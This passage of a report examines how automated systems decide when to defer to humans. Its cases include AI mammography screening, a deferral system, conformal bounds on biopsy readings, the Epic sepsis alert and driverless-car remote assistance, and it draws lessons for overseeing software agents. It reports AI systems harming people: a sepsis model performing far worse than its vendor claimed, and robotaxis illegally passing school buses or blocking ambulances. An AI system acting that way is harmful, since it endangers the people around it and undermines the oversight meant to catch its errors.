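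Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. This scenario is the closest parallel to an agent's unreviewed actions. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But the calculation includes only the cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only in follow-up of two to three years, which the 2025 paper doesn't cover.

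### Learning when to defer to a clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, applies learning-to-defer methods to diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and a journal version followed in 2023.

CoDoC learns from past cases that include the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the software and the clinician are right at each score, smoothing the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result. It then defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is more often right, usually the intermediate ones.

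Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, while human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. They report 25% fewer false positives, although their specificities of 96.1% and 96.9% imply about 20% fewer.

Deferring to a human doesn't always improve results. In a tuberculosis test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, all five commercial systems outperformed the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them by deferring roughly one case in three or four to a radiologist, but it didn't improve the other two. To check whether a better rule existed for those two, the researchers let CoDoC learn directly from the test data and defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still gained almost nothing, so no rule based only on those two systems' scores would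 have been worth the radiologists' time. An operator with labelled logs could run the same check before hiring reviewers.

These results are simulated. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical" because it used historical data. The clinicians had read every case, and they might perform differently if they saw only the uncertain ones. CoDoC also offers no bound on its error rate. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a later system for staging liver scarring, which builds on similar ideas, cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74–92% in tests.

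### A conformal bound on biopsy readings

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested software that decides whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer, with a formal bound on its error rate. If conformal prediction excludes neither "benign" nor "cancer", a pathologist has to decide.

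| Biopsies | Errors, software alone | Errors, with conformal prediction | Flagged for a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare kinds of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The system flagged most of the rare tissue as unfamiliar, but it made three errors in the 36 rare biopsies it decided alone (8%), compared with one in 619 for ordinary tissue. It missed one cancer and called two benign biopsies cancer. It did not correctly clear any of the 108 benign samples, many of which resemble cancer.

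Olsson and colleagues set the confidence level at 99.9%, but their calibration set was too small to support it. They calibrated separately for each diagnosis, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. Under the usual conformal rule, an error limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases of each. They appear to have left out the "+ 1" that creates this minimum. With it, their data support error limits of about 0.2% for benign biopsies and 0.3% for cancers. Those limits also assume that the biopsies are exchangeable, but the 837 samples came from only 123 men. The low error rate in the test is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

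When the researchers trained the software on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on another, the error rate exceeded the bound at every confidence level. The bound also failed on biopsies from two outside hospitals. A statistical test could detect the change after 49 biopsies from the new scanner and after 10 and 12 from the two hospitals. This would give a laboratory an early warning, but the laboratory would still need new calibration data before relying on the bound again.

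Olsson and colleagues estimated how well the system would work together with pathologists by assuming expert-level accuracy on the flagged biopsies, but did not test it on patients as they came in. Gade, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) have since used conformal prediction to flag unreliable outlines of the prostate on MRI scans, in *Impact of uncertainty quantification through conformal prediction on volume assessment*. That study was also retrospective and included 377 examinations.

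### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Hospitals sometimes adopt a score before anyone outside the company that sells it has checked it. In 2018, Epic, a maker of medical records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reads patient records instead of images and updates its score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

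In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The alert threshold was within Epic's recommended range, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

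About one alerted stay in eight involved sepsis, which is no worse than the yield of PRAIM's safety net. But doctors had already started treating most of those patients. The alert identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerted stays. PRAIM's warnings were more useful because they appeared only after a radiologist had overlooked something.

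The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which a University of Michigan researcher calls imprecise in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Later work suggested that the model's predictions were partly reflecting what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. A risk score for payments would have the same flaw if it rose only after the bookkeeper had phoned the supplier.

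A fixed threshold also produced more alerts when the mix of patients changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts grew by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but staff still had to deal with them.

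Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It outperformed the old version at all four health systems, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of the sepsis cases differed greatly:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerted visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
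|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The excluded patients developed sepsis within the first hour, when no blood count was available yet and the model's scores were unreliable. If these patients are counted as misses, the model catches only 42% of cases at the Michigan threshold.

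The alert burden looks heavier when researchers count individual scores instead of visits. To find one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

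### Formal bounds and tested thresholds

| System | How its threshold was set | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Top level of the software's ten-point scale | Randomised trial with follow-up for interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Chosen shares of past mammograms | Observational study in routine screening |
| CoDoC | Estimated accuracy of software and clinicians | Simulation on past cases |
| Prostate biopsies | Conformal prediction | Test on stored samples |
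| Epic's first sepsis model | Range recommended by the developer | Outside checks after adoption |

Only the biopsy system came with a formal bound, and its developers tested it only on stored samples. The system with the best evidence from real patients, MASAI, used a simple cutoff, but its trial showed with 95% confidence that the interval cancer rate under AI-supported reading was no higher than 1.92 per 1,000. This limit includes the radiologists' mistakes, whereas the biopsy system's conformal bound covers only the cases that the software decides alone. However, Olsson and colleagues needed just 837 biopsies for calibration, and a laboratory could repeat that after buying a new scanner, while nobody could repeat a two-year trial for each software update.

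### From patients to agent actions

Screening programmes change slowly. They invite women of the same ages every year or two, and tumours, unlike forgers, don't adapt to evade detection. Even so, the developers of PRAIM's software updated its AI models three times in about 20 months. Coding agents change far more often, so an agent tested in a trial with two years of follow-up would have been replaced by the time the trial ended.

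Radiologists are also much better reviewers than the people in most approval experiments. In MASAI's control group, about seven women in 1,000 had cancer, and two radiologists together caught 73.8% of the cases, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks are too different to compare directly. But the Swedish figure shows that people can catch most rare dangers if they have the right training and reviewing is their job, neither of which is true of a bookkeeper who approves payments between other tasks.

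Outcomes are harder to establish for agents. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent, and a biopsy can confirm it, but an agent's mistakes may surface late or never. Sepsis is an intermediate case. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an untreated case doesn't count. An alert can also look accurate because it prompted those orders. An escalation policy could look accurate for a similar reason if an operator labelled an action harmful whenever a reviewer refused it.

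A mammogram leads to one decision, which doesn't affect the next woman's images. An agent's actions depend on each other, so the sepsis alert is the closer comparison. At the University of Michigan, the alert's new version produced a median of 93 scores per patient, and each treatment changed the data behind the next score. Its AUROC was 0.82 when measured per visit but 0.75 for individual scores with a four-hour horizon. An operator who measures a risk score per task may likewise overestimate how well it picks out the one harmful action.

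Some of the procedures could still transfer to approving agent actions. Screening applies simple checks to many people and more demanding ones to few. Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, a panel of radiologists discussed about 118, the programme recalled 42, and 10 had a biopsy. Similarly, a firm could have a clerk compare the account numbers on all flagged payments and phone the supplier only about those that don't match.

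The safety net might transfer as well. The bookkeeper would judge each payment without seeing the software's assessment, so the software wouldn't influence their first judgement. If they approved a payment that the software rated very risky, a warning, such as "account number changed since last month", would appear before the money left. Warnings would interrupt them only in these cases.

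## Records from driverless cars that ask people for help

Like an office agent, a driverless taxi needs a rule for when to act alone and when to ask a person, but in traffic, waiting for an answer can itself do harm. Much of the public record dates from early 2026, when Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. California's regulator also questioned Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, about cars that had stood still in San Francisco during a power cut.

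### How a request works

A Waymo car sends a request when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the software does this even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available worker certified for that kind of question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the worker sees live, rewindable video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker then answers the question, recommends a lane or proposes a path. Workers don't watch cars between requests, so they can't correct a mistake that the software doesn't detect.

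Waymo calls workers' answers advice because the software keeps control and can reject them. In one of its videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested path. The car also keeps making decisions during most requests, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker answers. These requests are closer to notifications than to approval prompts.

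Motional's system is more like an approval prompt. The car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, and a worker approves the plan or suggests another. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays cover only one-way data transmission, not the time a worker needs to think.

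| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does without help | Transmission delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Pulls over if it loses the connection | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Can pull over by itself | Up to 333 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Stays stopped in a safe position | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
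| May Mobility | Approve or suggest unusual manoeuvres | Not described | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Moves to a safe state if it loses the connection | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not described | Not disclosed |

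### How often cars ask, and how many people answer

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get human help. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, but gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so the total itself could have risen or fallen.

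Waymo disclosed that in February 2026 about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. Each worker covers fewer cars if part of the fleet is parked. The fleet made 400,000 trips a week, which is about 34 trips per hour for each worker on duty. If a request took 30 seconds of a worker's time, the team could handle at most about 3.5 requests per trip. These figures rule out constant human guidance, but cars could be asking for help several times per trip or only once in a hundred trips. The figures are probably out of date, because Waymo had grown from six cities to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

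The average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", including the worker's thinking time. Waymo hasn't published the longest waits, which matter most when many cars ask at once.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

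According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

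Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, almost twice the number of cars in the area. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests the cars sent, how long people took to answer or how many stops were caused by late answers.

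*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending new rides doesn't clear the cars already on the street.

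Emergency dispatchers then had to wait for people at Waymo too. They called the company's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing using expected trips, mileage, and request rates by city and time of day. It can use those figures to predict a busy Friday evening, but not a fire at a substation. The power cut led hundreds of cars to request help at the same time for the same reason.

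An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can overwhelm a team. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends a request about once every half hour, 100 requests arrive per minute, which the team can handle. Then the traffic lights fail around 600 of the cars, which now send a request after every three minutes of driving. If the workers answer requests in the order they arrive, every car waits about five minutes for an answer, including cars in cities with working traffic lights. Avoiding the queue would take about 125 workers, although the outage affects only a fifth of the fleet.

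Software agents could cause the same kind of surge. If a bank changes its payment page, every agent that pays invoices through it may ask for help within the same hour. An operator who sets the number of reviewers by the average escalation rate would then have too few, even if the average is accurate.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. An operator of software agents could easily add a similar alert. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This resembles raising the threshold for asking when reviewers are busy, and it is safe only if the checks had been preventing little harm.

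Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company says there were no incidents. If those crossings were independent, the upper limit on the incident rate would be about 0.04% by the rule of three. But they all happened on one day in one city, and workers had confirmed some of them. It would be more useful to know how often workers told a car to wait. If they almost never did, the checks caused long delays for little benefit.

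Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. A firm could similarly stop its agents from starting new tasks when reviewers fall behind. This would slow the queue's growth but wouldn't help agents already waiting for approval.

### When pausing is dangerous

A paused payment usually does no harm, but a car waiting at a junction can block an ambulance. Waymo's letter describes a fallback in which a car that loses its connection finds a place to pull over. During the power cut, however, a car could have a working connection and still get a late answer, and according to Waymo's filing, the cars "wait until their requests are addressed".

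Aurora sets a stricter requirement for its trucks, whose safety should not depend on a remote worker responding. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback state, citing the cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

Some software tasks also have points where stopping is harmful. An agent that takes a shop's website offline for an update and then asks for approval keeps customers out until someone answers. It should ask before it takes the site offline, when waiting does little harm. The operator needs to decide in advance what the agent does if nobody answers. Blocking the action, the usual default in AWS's guidance, works only if the agent has stopped in a safe state. If the shop's site is already offline, restoring the old version would be safer.

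Remote staff can't always resolve a dangerous pause. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer drove away a Waymo car that had got in the way of emergency crews at a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In another incident in Austin, a worker answered promptly enough but gave the wrong answer, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

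On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to stay stopped. After three other vehicles had passed the bus, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no collision. When the board published these findings, the investigation was still open and had not determined a cause.

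The car had correctly stopped, and it broke the law only after a person reviewed the situation. The violation would therefore count towards a total harm rate but not an executed-harm rate.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it couldn't resolve, so this check is likely to be weakest when the car most needs help. The office also asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video. Neither seems likely, since the worker was in Michigan and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed.

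The incident also makes it harder to distinguish advice from command, because the software was formally free to ignore the answer but drove on after receiving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suggests that during the few tens of seconds a car waits for remote help, it might count as a driver-assistance system, which needs human supervision.

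Waymo had already recalled its cars for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. These reports don't show how many of the other cars had asked a person before passing.

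### Error rates and legal limits

Waymo hasn't published how often its remote workers give wrong answers, and a single wrong answer isn't enough to estimate the rate. The company logs every interaction, grades workers on correctness and speed, and withdraws their certificates after mistakes. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the programme in 2025. Waymo could measure the error rate by sending workers recorded scenes with known answers, much as it already does in training.

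The companies also describe their triggers only in general terms, such as "ambiguous" or "unusual". None of the seven letters gives a numerical threshold for asking, a risk target or a bound on harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars ask too often or too rarely.

Waymo publishes crash rates, which include the effects of remote workers' mistakes. It reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers had in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the whole system, but crash counts leave out other failures, such as illegally passing a school bus or delaying an ambulance. California requires companies to report stops of two minutes or longer, but Waymo treats those reports as confidential and made an exception only for the power cut. San Francisco still can't see where the cars stopped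 or for how long.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on response times. A California law required companies to provide, by July 2026, a hotline on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. A bill, SB 1246, was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). It would require a technician to reach the scene of an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company could meet that target over a year even if its technicians were late to every car on the night of a power cut.
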